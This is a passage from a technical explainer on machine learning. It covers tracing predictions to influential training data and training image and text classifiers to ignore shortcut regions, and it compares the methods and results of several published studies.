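$$S(z_{\text{train}},z_{\text{test}})=\frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{test}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{test}}\rVert},\qquad g=\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

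A positive score means that a small training step on the training image should also lower the loss on the test image. A negative score means that the step should raise it. The region scores are then the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image:

$$\text{map}=\nabla_{x_{\text{train}}}\,S(z_{\text{train}},z_{\text{test}})$$

This is an ordinary input gradient, computed for the similarity score instead of a class score. To reduce noise, Bacha and George applied SmoothGrad with 50 copies of the training image.

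The same training image gets different maps for different test images. In a photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image was labelled "person" and the dog when it was labelled "dog". The method also offered an explanation for a naturally occurring error, in which the network classified a sheep as a dog. The two most harmful training images were a dalmatian that looked similar to the sheep and a picture of a dog and a sheep, in which the map highlighted the dog.

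Preferring cosine similarity because its results look sensible relies partly on plausibility, but an outlier may really have shaped the model. When Koh and Liang left the Hessian out of their formula for a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image seemed helpful, although many were harmful.

A test on small language models also gives reason for caution. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on the full data and another without all the sentences they could find that had a certain grammatical construction or supported a certain fact. They then examined the test cases that only the first model had learned, which a good attribution method should trace back to the removed sentences. Of three methods, gradient similarity was always the weakest, and K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian, was the most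 consistent. Even with the best method, removed sentences made up between 30% and 86% of the ten top-ranked examples, depending on the construction, and at most 35% for facts. Many of the other examples were indirectly relevant, such as a sentence that mentions Paris but not France.

### Testing the maps

Bacha and George checked their maps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They trained a network on 90% of the training images. For each of 50 test images, they then chose the 20 most helpful images from the remaining 10%. In each helpful image they kept only the highest-scoring pixels, or the same number of random ones, and replaced the rest with the dataset's mean. They then took one training step on the result and measured how the loss on the test image changed. A negative change means the step helped.

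| Pixels kept | Random pixels | Highest-scoring pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | -0.083 | -0.156 | -0.073 (-0.116 to -0.030) |
| 20% | +0.083 | -0.078 | -0.161 (-0.215 to -0.108) |
| 30% | +0.074 | -0.042 | -0.116 (-0.164 to -0.068) |
| 40% | +0.050 | -0.052 | -0.103 (-0.147 to -0.059) |
| 50% | -0.009 | -0.066 | -0.058 (-0.100 to -0.015) |
| 60% | -0.031 | -0.086 | -0.055 (-0.096 to -0.013) |
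| 70% | -0.079 | -0.100 | -0.021 (-0.057 to +0.016) |
| 100% | -0.218 | -0.218 | 0 |

The highest-scoring pixels helped more than random ones up to 60%, so the maps contain information about which pixels matter. At 70% the interval includes zero. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they were computed as if the 1,000 pairs were independent, although each test image appears in 20 of them. The intact image helped more than any masked version, which may mean that the low-scoring pixels also matter or that the masking itself did harm.

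The larger limitation is that one extra training step on an image outside the training set measures what the network would learn next, whereas a developer investigating an existing error wants to know what the network learned from its training images.

In a second experiment, Bacha and George trained 17 new networks to classify dogs, ships and automobiles. Each network's training set had a coloured patch on a different share of the dog pictures, from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the networks misclassified more ships that carried the patch, and more of the strongest pixels in the maps of the most harmful training images fell inside the patch. Some of the increase in the maps may reflect only that more of those training images had a patch to highlight. The test ships also carried the patch, so an ordinary heat map could have found it too. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how well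 the method works when the test image lacks the cue, which is when the method is most useful.

Better estimates of training influence now exist. *MAGIC* (2025) calculates the influence function exactly by differentiating through the whole training run, and predicts the effect of changes to the training data almost perfectly. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that such a calculation takes about as much computation as training the model. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) adds that whether the results are valid depends on the training recipe, because the calculation requires training to be smooth. MAGIC scores whole examples rather than regions within them.

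*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the search for regions to small vision-language models. Its method, MOSAIC, uses features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the model to trace a prediction to training examples, and then to image patches and phrases within them. In one test, removing the 256 highest-scoring features changed 38.3% of answers, while removing the most active features changed 8.3%. This is good evidence that the high-scoring features affect the model's answers, but not that the training examples do. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their scores only approximate the effect of full retraining.

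### Removing or strengthening a training example's effect

A developer who has found the red square could delete the affected images and retrain, but in the sheep experiment this would leave few or no sheep. Masking the square keeps the sheep images, but if the developer covers it with grey, every sheep picture has a grey square instead, which predicts the label just as well. To prevent this, the developer would have to mask the same corner in the cow pictures too, or fill the square with realistic content.

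Another option is to leave out part of training. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) divided training on the CelebA dataset into ten stages, estimated how much each contributed to a model's reliance on a misleading feature, and retrained the model without the stages that had the strongest effects. The estimates correlated highly with the results of retraining. Skipping a stage also discards whatever else the model learned in it.

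Further training can change a model without retraining it from scratch. Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) did this in *FASTIF* with BERT, an early transformer, which was trained on about 390,000 pairs of sentences to decide whether the second follows from the first. Such models often predict that it does when the second sentence reuses words from the first, as in "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". The HANS test set contains pairs designed to expose this shortcut.

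FastIF made it practical to search for influential training examples repeatedly by cutting the time for a search from over two hours to about a minute and a half. It did this mainly by considering only the 1,000 training examples most similar to the test example in the model's internal representation. Similarity is a rough filter, and even a shortlist of 5,000 contained only about 20% of the most influential examples. After Guo and colleagues retrained the model, the loss on the test example generally rose if they had deleted the helpful examples they found and fell if they had deleted harmful ones. Deleting a single example had little effect.

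One way to correct errors is to take ten labelled validation examples, called anchors, find training examples that are helpful for them, take a gradient step on ten of those, and repeat the process ten times. A gradient step on an example roughly approximates retraining with extra weight on it, and scaling the step by the inverse Hessian would make the approximation closer. In 2020, this method raised accuracy on HANS, a difficult test set, by more than 5.8% on average, about 2.5% more than training on the anchors themselves. Choosing helpful examples from new datasets raised accuracy by more than 5.9% on HANS and 2.7% on ANLI, another difficult test set. The method had little effect on Amazon reviews, perhaps because the anchors did not represent the test data well.

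*HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) added a person to the process. For each anchor, FastIF suggests helpful training examples, and the person rates from 1 to 5 how similar each is to the anchor, meaning whether both could lead the model to the same shortcut. The software then creates paraphrased copies of each example, ten times its rating (30 copies for a rating of 3), and trains the model on them. The survey *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) classes HILDIF with methods that use human feedback to change the data rather than to add a penalty to the training loss.

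The table shows accuracy on HANS pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first. The second sentence reuses words from the first in any order, repeats a continuous stretch of it, or repeats a complete grammatical unit from it. All methods used five anchors with 20 training examples each.

| Further training | Reused words | Continuous stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
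| None | 1.0% | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| Random anchors, no copies or ratings | 1.1% | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| Chosen anchors and copies, no ratings | 3.8% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| HILDIF with chosen anchors | 20.8% | 18.8% | 41.6% |

HILDIF improved most on these pairs, but guessing would have scored 50%. On pairs where the second sentence does follow, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 92.7% for reused words and from 99.0% to 90.8% for grammatical units. One expert gave all the ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how well HILDIF would work with other people's ratings.

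The second row follows FastIF's approach but shows almost none of its gains, likely partly because Guo and colleagues took their anchors from HANS and ran ten rounds, while Zylberajch and colleagues ran one round and used HANS only for testing. Ratings also helped little when the anchors were random. Both methods seem to depend on someone first finding examples of the failure.

FastIF and HILDIF also increase the influence of whole training examples, including any shortcuts in them. For a misclassified sheep, the most helpful training images may well be other sheep with red squares, and further training on those could make the network rely on the square even more. A map of the influential regions in a training image could help the developer notice the square and mask it before training further.

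## Training a model to ignore a marked region

A developer who has found a shortcut such as the red square can also change the training loss and leave the training images as they are. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced a penalty that discourages the model's output from being sensitive to small changes in regions someone has marked as irrelevant. The developer doesn't have to choose a baseline, because the images stay the same.

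### The three terms of the loss

The loss is

$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_n\sum_k y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}}$$

Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$ for example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives the correct labels higher probabilities. The second term multiplies the input gradient by a rationale mask $A$, which is 1 for every input value someone has marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, so only the gradient inside the marked region adds to the loss. The third term is a standard penalty on large weights $\theta_i$.

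Suppose a classifier separates two digits using the digit's shape, $x_1$, and a grey patch in the corner, $x_2$. In every training image, both are 1 for one digit and −1 for the other. The log odds are $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The mask covers the patch, so the gradient in the second term is $w_2(1-2p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first class. The table gives the terms for one training image, before they are multiplied by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

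| Log odds | Right answers | Right reasons | Small weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4x_1$ (shape only) | 0.018 | 0 | 16 |
| $4x_2$ (patch only) | 0.018 | 14.9 | 16 |
| $2x_1+2x_2$ (both) | 0.018 | 3.7 | 8 |

All three models give the correct digit a probability of 0.98, so the first term does not distinguish between them. The third term favours the model that uses both cues, and only the second favours the model that uses the shape alone.

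The logarithm keeps the gradient large when the output flattens out near 1. For the patch-only model, the gradient of the probability itself, $w_2\,p(1-p)$, is only 0.07, while the gradient of the summed logarithms is 3.9 in size. Ross and colleagues found that penalising the gradient of the logarithms worked best in practice. They chose to shrink gradients in irrelevant regions rather than enlarge them in relevant ones, partly because of this flattening and partly because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

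Developers usually choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. This fails if the held-out data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value prevented the model from learning from the labels, and its predictions were no better than chance.

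### The decoy digits

To test the penalty, Ross and colleagues added a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of each picture in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training pictures, from white for 0 to nearly black for 9, but was random in the test pictures. A small network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training pictures but only 55% on the test pictures. When the researchers marked the squares as regions to ignore and added the penalty, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as when the network was trained on ordinary digits.

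The researchers could easily mask the square in every training picture because they had put it there. A second experiment suggests that far fewer masks can be enough. A network trained on tiny coloured pictures could learn either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Without masks, it always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 masked pictures, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included masked pictures.

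*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) repeated the decoy experiment with a different network. The penalty raised average accuracy from 63.9% to 92.2%, and accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures from 22.4% to 85.4%. The paper argues that the gradient at a single point is an unreliable target, since a tiny change inside the marked region can alter it drastically, so its own method also limits the gradient for nearby versions of the region. The strictest variant of this method reached 97.0% on average and 94.7% on the worst group.

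### A plant disease model that looked at the background

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, used the penalty within a procedure they call *explanatory interactive learning*. The model predicts a label and produces an explanation, such as a heat map. If the label is wrong, a person corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks that region. The model then trains again with the corrections, and the cycle repeats until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

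The marks can be used in training either to add a penalty to the loss or to create *counterexamples*, which are copies of the image with the same label but random content in the marked region. Counterexamples work with any model, including one without gradients. Schramowski and colleagues compared the two approaches on pictures of clothing with decoy squares, using a simulated user who marked every square correctly. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per training picture, and 85% with either three counterexamples per picture or the penalty.

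In their main case, the researchers infected sugar beet plants with *Cercospora beticola*, a fungus that causes leaf spots. They cut small discs from healthy and infected leaves and placed them on agar, a nutrient jelly. They photographed each disc on five consecutive days with a hyperspectral camera, which records many wavelengths, some invisible to people. A network classified the 2,410 images with 99% balanced accuracy. This was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

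Grad-CAM maps showed that the network recognised infected samples mostly by the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently. After looking at the predictions and maps, a biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers then made a mask covering everything except the leaf in each image and retrained the network, applying the penalty to gradients in the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. The biologist made only this one general correction, and the researchers simulated the image-by-image exchange that the procedure describes.

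After retraining, the maps highlighted only the leaf, and often the spots on it. The researchers had no test set without the shortcut, so they made one by replacing the background. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Background in the test images | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Average colour of the backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

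The four-point drop on unchanged images does not necessarily reflect a loss of skill, because the agar in those images still indicates the correct answer. With the second replacement, the original network did no better than guessing. Some of its decline may come from the artificial backgrounds, which neither network had seen in training. Its results also depend on which colour fills the gap, much more than the corrected network's do. These figures are better evidence than the improved maps, because the researchers chose $\lambda_1$ for producing good-looking maps. A lower score for a region also does not by itself show that the model has stopped using it.

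The correction didn't fully work on ordinary colour images of the same leaves. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the network still partly relied on the background, although the researchers tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.1 to 1,000. They think the correction worked better on the hyperspectral images because that network could use differences in the leaf tissue at wavelengths that an ordinary camera doesn't record. If so, the penalty's success depends on the model finding another good cue.

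Ghitu and colleagues also tested the original penalty on the plant data. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 52.5% to 64.8%, but the standard deviation between training runs was 20.6 percentage points, so a developer could not rely on the improvement. Their strictest variant reached 82.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

Schramowski and colleagues also tested how explanations affect trust. They showed 106 people a simulated classifier whose accuracy rose to 100% over 30 small images. Participants who saw explanations that came to show a wrong rule trusted the classifier less than those who saw correct explanations or none. Participants couldn't correct the explanations, so the study doesn't show whether doing so would restore trust.

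### Setting a score other than zero

The penalty and the counterexamples both push a region's score towards zero. That suits the agar, but a person may think that a region should count for less or more than it does. *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) presents a method that lets the user choose the score. For occlusion, the method adds a copy of the example with the feature set to its baseline value and the chosen score subtracted from the original label.

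Take a linear model that computes $2x+4$, where $x$ is the feature in question and 4 is the contribution of everything else. If $x$ is 3 and its baseline is 1, the output is 10 and the occlusion score is $2\times(3-1)=4$. Suppose 10 is the correct output, but the user says the score should be 1. The original example stays in the training data, and the method adds a copy with $x=1$ and a label of $10-1=9$. A model with weight $w$ that fits both examples must satisfy

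$$3w+c=10,\qquad w+c=9$$

where $c$ is the new contribution of everything else. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $2w=1$, so the weight has to fall from 2 to 0.5. The rest of the model has to make up the difference, and $c$ rises from 4 to 8.5.

With a chosen score of 0, the copy would keep the label 10 and the weight would become 0. An ordinary counterexample does the same, which is wrong if the feature should have a weight of 0.5. A chosen score of 6 would give the copy a label of 4 and raise the weight to 3, so the method can also increase a feature's influence. But if other training examples support the old weight, the trained weight will end up between the old value and the intended one.

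In this calculation, a user who says the score should be 1 is also saying that the correct output would be 9 if the feature had its baseline value. A wrong score therefore adds a wrongly labelled example to the training data.

Michiels and colleagues tested the method on random linear models with five features, taking the correct scores from the true model. One example with a full set of corrected scores fixed the model completely. For comparison, they repeatedly set the score of the least important feature to zero, and the error grew without settling. They found a similar but milder pattern when predicting house prices, where zeroing did worse than making no corrections. These comparisons put zeroing at a disadvantage, because the least important feature can still matter. For a real shortcut, the correct score is zero, so the two methods add the same examples.

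A version for Shapley values worked less well than the one for occlusion. Shapley values don't determine what the model should output for each combination of present and absent features, so Michiels and colleagues assumed that a feature adds the same amount in every combination. In the A, B, C model, this assumption would give the input without B a label of 2.5 instead of the correct 3.

In a final experiment, the researchers acted as the experts. They turned the phrase "women and children first" into scores for passengers on the Titanic, relative to a 28-year-old man travelling second class without siblings. A model trained with these scores predicted survival better than one trained without them, and better than one trained only with features marked as irrelevant. The outcome was yes or no, so each score could only be −1, 0 or 1. Deciding whether a score should be 1 or 4 may be much harder,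 and the researchers acknowledge that correcting scores could take longer than labelling more examples.

### What masks cost

Masks can cost more than they save. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that crowd workers charge 1.2 cents to label an image and 3.6 cents to draw a box. Models trained with such markings needed at least three times fewer images, and up to ten times fewer when the dataset was very small, and the paper concludes that the markings are worth buying. But an image with both a label and a box costs 4.8 cents, as much as four labels, so the boxes save money only if they reduce the number of images more than fourfold. A threefold reduction is too small, while a tenfold reduction is more than enough. The calculation changes if images are scarce or if only a specialist can draw the boxes.

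Ghitu and colleagues found that their method worked with masks for only 20% of the training examples, and that the quality of the masks mattered more than their number. Masks that were too large did the most damage because they also covered parts of the image that the model should use, while masks that were too small had little effect.

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) reports that one of its losses still worked well when the researchers enlarged the boxes by up to 50%. The two results are compatible because these boxes mark what the model *should* use. Enlarging them lets in some background, whereas enlarging a mask for a shortcut penalises the model for using the object itself.

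Segmentation software can draw masks automatically, but *From Attribution to Action* (2025) found that these masks can be imprecise and make the model worse. Masks drawn by people can also be wrong. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) uses masks or boxes to train image classifiers and programs that click on screen elements. It notes that people may leave out useful context, so its method penalises regions outside the mask only when they strongly influence the prediction.

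### Choosing the regions automatically

Ross and colleagues also proposed a method that needs no human masks. They train a model, mask the pixels with the largest gradients in each picture, and train a new model with the penalty on those pixels. Repeating this produces several models that rely on different cues, and an expert can choose among them. On the decoy digits, the second model reached the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary digits. Some later models started using the grey squares again, so the expert cannot choose the last one by default.

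Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera (2024), in *X-SHIELD*, do the opposite and hide the regions that matter least to the model. Their method divides each picture into 64 squares, ranks them by the size of their gradients, and fills a chosen percentage of the lowest-ranked squares with the picture's average colour. It then adds a penalty for any difference between the predictions for the full picture $x$ and the partly hidden picture $x'$:

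$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty is zero when hiding the squares leaves the prediction unchanged.

X-SHIELD was more accurate than ordinary training in 13 of 14 comparisons across seven datasets and two networks, with gains of up to 1.8 percentage points. For most datasets, X-SHIELD's accuracy was the best result from several hiding percentages, which favors it in the comparison. Hiding random squares gave similar accuracy, and the difference was not significant. Choosing squares by their gradients therefore seems to add little accuracy, although it made LIME's explanations of the trained model more consistent between runs.

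The method is also poorly suited to removing shortcuts. In the decoy digits, the grey square would probably rank among the most important regions, so X-SHIELD would leave it visible and hide parts of the picture that the model already ignores.

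## Does penalising a region's attribution change what the model uses?

A gradient penalty lowers a region's score directly, but it reduces the region's influence only if the two are linked. Suppose again that a grey patch $x_2$ is 1 for one digit and −1 for the other in every training image, and that a model computes the log odds as

$$6x_2-2x_2^3$$

The result is 4 when the patch is 1 and −4 when it is −1, so the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.98. The gradient, $6-6x_2^2$, is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero even though the prediction depends entirely on the patch.

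*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) proves that this weakness is general for a simple family of models. Even if the gradient is zero at every training point, the output can still change when the irrelevant feature moves further from those points, unless the model is very smooth. Forcing a model to be that smooth can make it less accurate. The paper instead proposes altering the marked region during training and teaching the model to give the right answer anyway.

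### Clothing on photographs

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared constraining the attribution scores with changing the training images. They made each image in their dataset by pasting an item from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, onto a CIFAR-10 photograph at a random size, angle and position. The model has to identify which of ten kinds of item the image shows. The item's exact outline serves as the rationale mask.

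Three versions of the dataset each contain a different planted shortcut. In the patch version, the colour of a square in the upper left corner indicates the class, much as markers and borders do in some photographs of skin lesions. In the background version, each kind of item tends to appear on one kind of photograph, such as photographs of ships. In the colour version, a tint covers the whole image, imitating differences between scanners or hospitals. The cue matches the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, whereas a random cue would match in 10%. A clean version has no shortcut.

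The researchers used ResNet-18, trained from scratch, and ViT-B/16, an image transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The results below are for ResNet-18 unless stated otherwise. ViT-B/16 started out more accurate, so it had less room to improve, but its results supported the same overall conclusions about accuracy, reliance and plausibility.

### Four ways to use the same mask

Each training objective adds one term to the ordinary loss, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$.

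| Objective | Added term | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $\mathrm{CE}(f(x_e),\,y)$ | Recognising the item on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | $\mathrm{KL}(f(x_u),\,\text{uniform})$ | Giving all ten classes the same probability when the item is covered |
| Invariance | $\lVert \xi\odot(1-E)\rVert_1$ | Moving region scores from the surroundings to the item |
| Alignment | $1-\cos(\xi,\,E)$ | Spreading region scores evenly over the item |

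CE is the cross-entropy loss and $y$ is the correct label. In $x_e$, the dataset's average background colour replaces everything except the item. In $x_u$, a circle covers the item. The mask $E$ is 1 on the item and 0 elsewhere. $\xi$ is the map of absolute input gradients, scaled to sum to 1.

Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the training images, while Invariance and Alignment constrain the scores without changing the images. Alignment is stricter than Invariance. If an item covers 100 pixels and one pixel has the entire score, the Invariance term is 0, but the cosine is only 0.1, so the Alignment term is 0.9.

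Because of the scaling, a model can also satisfy Invariance while still using the shortcut. If the patch and the item each have a total gradient of 1, half the score lies outside the item. If the model becomes nine times as sensitive to the item, that share falls to 10%, although its sensitivity to the patch hasn't changed.

### Accuracy with a random shortcut

Dembinsky and colleagues tested every model on images with the same shortcut as in training and on images with a random one. As the shortcut became stronger, the unguided model did better on the matching images and worse on the random ones, which shows that it had learned the shortcuts. The effect was especially large with patches and tints.

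With a random shortcut, the objectives that change the input improved accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while the attribution constraints improved it by at most 1.6. Sufficiency produced the clearest gains, mainly for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. Uncertainty rarely helped, possibly because a model can learn to recognise the covering circle and be uncertain only when the circle is present.

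None of the objectives produced a notable gain on the clean dataset, which had no shortcut to correct. Several of the gains elsewhere came with lower accuracy on images that still had the training shortcut, as one would expect if the model relied less on a useful cue.

Sufficiency worked less well against the colour cast because the tint also covers the item. Cutting out a tinted shoe removes the photograph behind it but leaves the shoe's tint and correct label, so the model can still learn the class from the colour. A mask can only separate cues that are in different places. To remove the colour cue, a developer would have to change the colours, for example by training on randomly tinted copies. Invariance and Alignment were more competitive against the colour cast, but their gains were still small and inconsistent.

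### Item or shortcut?

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a model has switched to the item, so Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the models on images containing only the item or only the shortcut. They calculated a foreground preference:

$$\Phi=A_{\text{item only}}-A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy. A model that gets 40% right from items alone and 90% from shortcuts alone has a preference of −50 points.

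The unguided model relied more on the patch than on the item at every correlation strength, even when the two matched in only half of the training images. It relied more on backgrounds and tints than on the item only as the correlation grew. Sufficiency shifted reliance towards the item most reliably, again for patches and strong backgrounds. Invariance and Alignment had smaller and less consistent effects. Uncertainty sometimes reduced accuracy on the shortcut alone, but often reduced it on the item alone too.

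This test somewhat favours Sufficiency, which trains on the same kind of item-only images, so some of the improvement on them may come from that training. The lower accuracy on shortcut-only images and the better results with random shortcuts don't have this problem.

### More plausible heat maps

The objectives ranked differently when Dembinsky and colleagues measured plausibility as the share of a heat map's total score that falls on the item. Invariance and Alignment increased this share by up to 14 points on average, while Sufficiency had a modest effect. The result is unsurprising for plain gradient maps, because Invariance penalises exactly the share that falls outside the item.

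The improvement was similar when measured with SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also use gradients, but weaker and less consistent with occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image. If the models had stopped using the surroundings, the maps from those three methods should have improved as much.

### Why faithfulness can fall

To measure faithfulness, the researchers erased parts of each image in order of their scores, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and checked whether the predicted class stayed the same. The Decaying Degradation Score (DDS) compares the two:

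$$\text{DDS}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,(L_i-M_i),\qquad w_i=\Big(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

$M_i$ is 1 if the prediction stays the same after the $i$ highest-scoring parts are erased and 0 if it changes. $L_i$ is defined the same way for the lowest-scoring parts. If the map is faithful, the prediction should change early when the highest-scoring parts are erased first and late when the lowest-scoring parts are erased first. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for the first step and shrinks quickly, so the early steps count most.

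Suppose an image has three parts: a patch, an item and the rest. A model uses only the patch, and its map ranks the patch first. Erasing the patch changes the prediction immediately, while erasing the other two parts first does not, so the DDS is 1 + 0.30 = 1.30.

After guided training, the model changes its answer if either the patch or the item is missing. This is an improvement, because the item now affects the prediction. But if training has given the patch the lowest score on the map, erasing the lowest-scoring part also changes the prediction immediately, and the DDS falls to 0. The DDS would be 1 if the map ranked the patch second.

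Dembinsky and colleagues think something like this happened when they combined all four objectives against a patch with 95% correlation. Accuracy with random patches rose, and the model relied more on the item, which the heat maps also highlighted more. Yet DDS fell across the explanation methods, probably because the maps' emphasis on the item had increased more than the model's reliance on it. Using sufficiency alone gave a similar result on backgrounds with 95% correlation, where accuracy and foreground preference improved but DDS fell for all six methods.

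The pattern did not always hold. Invariance and Alignment raised DDS for some gradient maps, and ViT's scores, which often started lower, improved more often. A high DDS does not indicate a good model, because an unguided model can get one when its map correctly highlights the patch the model should not be using.

### Do the results hold for real X-rays?

Pasted shoes and coloured squares are much simpler than most real shortcuts. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) had already made a similar comparison on chest X-rays. In the first task, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital's collection, and the test data reversed this relationship. In the second, pneumonia was linked in the same way to the direction of the X-ray beam. The masks marked the area a model should use, which was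 a circle that left out the image's edges in the first task and boxes around the signs of pneumonia in the second.

The table gives the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is chance). Overlap compares the strongest pixels in the gradient map with the mask, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC | Overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Overlap |
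|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Only on masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Original gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

ActDiff shows the model each image with and without the area around the relevant region, and penalises differences between the two internal representations. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the outputs for the two classes.

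Training on masked images improved the models in both tasks but not their maps. For pneumonia, GradMask produced the best maps but a model no better than chance, while ActDiff produced the best model but slightly worse maps than ordinary training. These results agree with the clothing benchmark. However, the two gradient penalties gave very different results for enlarged hearts, so the exact form of the penalty clearly matters.

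Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a filter from inside the mask that also responds to something similar outside it. Shortcuts inside the mask, such as the tint on the shoe, also remain. Masking can also hurt performance when there is no shortcut to remove. When beam direction was balanced between sick and healthy patients, masking lowered the AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.50.

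### A better signal than the gradient

Dembinsky and colleagues used only the plain gradient to guide Invariance and Alignment, so their results don't rule out better attribution constraints. Heo and colleagues compared the gradient penalty with their own approach. Their approach searches for the small change inside the marked region that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to withstand it. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group of images. The decoy digits here are a harder version in which the decoy fills half the picture.

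| Training | Decoy digits | Plant disease | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Altered regions | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The gradient penalty changed behaviour in all three cases, but altering the region worked better. For the decoy digits, combining the two worked far better than either alone. The penalty alone made the gradient inside the decoy tiny, but it was still about a quarter as large as in the rest of the picture, probably because the penalty had flattened the model everywhere. Altering the region alone was also not enough, because the worst change is hard to find when half of all pixels are irrelevant.

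The averages can hide serious side effects. In the skin lesion data, about half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch beside them. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. With both methods, accuracy on cancers fell only to 70.4%, but in a clinic that loss would still outweigh the gain on harmless lesions.

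Ghitu and colleagues also found that their more robust method maintained worst-group accuracy far better than the original penalty when data and masks were scarce.

### Choosing the strength without clean data

The method also requires choosing $\lambda$. In their main analysis, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts, although an appendix describes tuning on the validation set. Picking the best of five test results can make a useless objective look slightly helpful. The bias was probably small, because there was no notable gain on the clean dataset.

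Choosing $\lambda$ is a larger problem in practice. As with the original penalty, a developer who has only biased images cannot rely on accuracy to choose it, because accuracy on those images would favour weak guidance. Viviano and colleagues tuned their methods on validation images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the right answer, and Heo and colleagues did the same for the decoy digits. The published gains therefore reflect good tuning, and a developer without such images should expect smaller ones.

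### When constraining the explanation helped

The four objectives come from *VisFIS*, in which Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) got much better results from attribution constraints. They trained models to answer questions about pictures and chose the settings using data with the same biases as the training set. The test questions had a different mix of opening words and answers, so models that guessed from the wording did worse. On CLEVR-XAI, a set of generated scenes with exact masks, a model called UpDn answered 36.8% of these questions correctly without guidance and 43.8% with all four objectives.

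Earlier research found that such gains could persist with random masks, which would mean the model learned nothing from the human markings. Ying and colleagues therefore repeated the training with random masks for one objective at a time.

| Objective | Accuracy with this objective alone | Accuracy with all four, but random masks for this one |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 40.9% | 36.7% |
| Uncertainty | 38.3% | 41.9% |
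| Invariance | 38.9% | 44.2% |
| Alignment | 41.6% | 39.6% |

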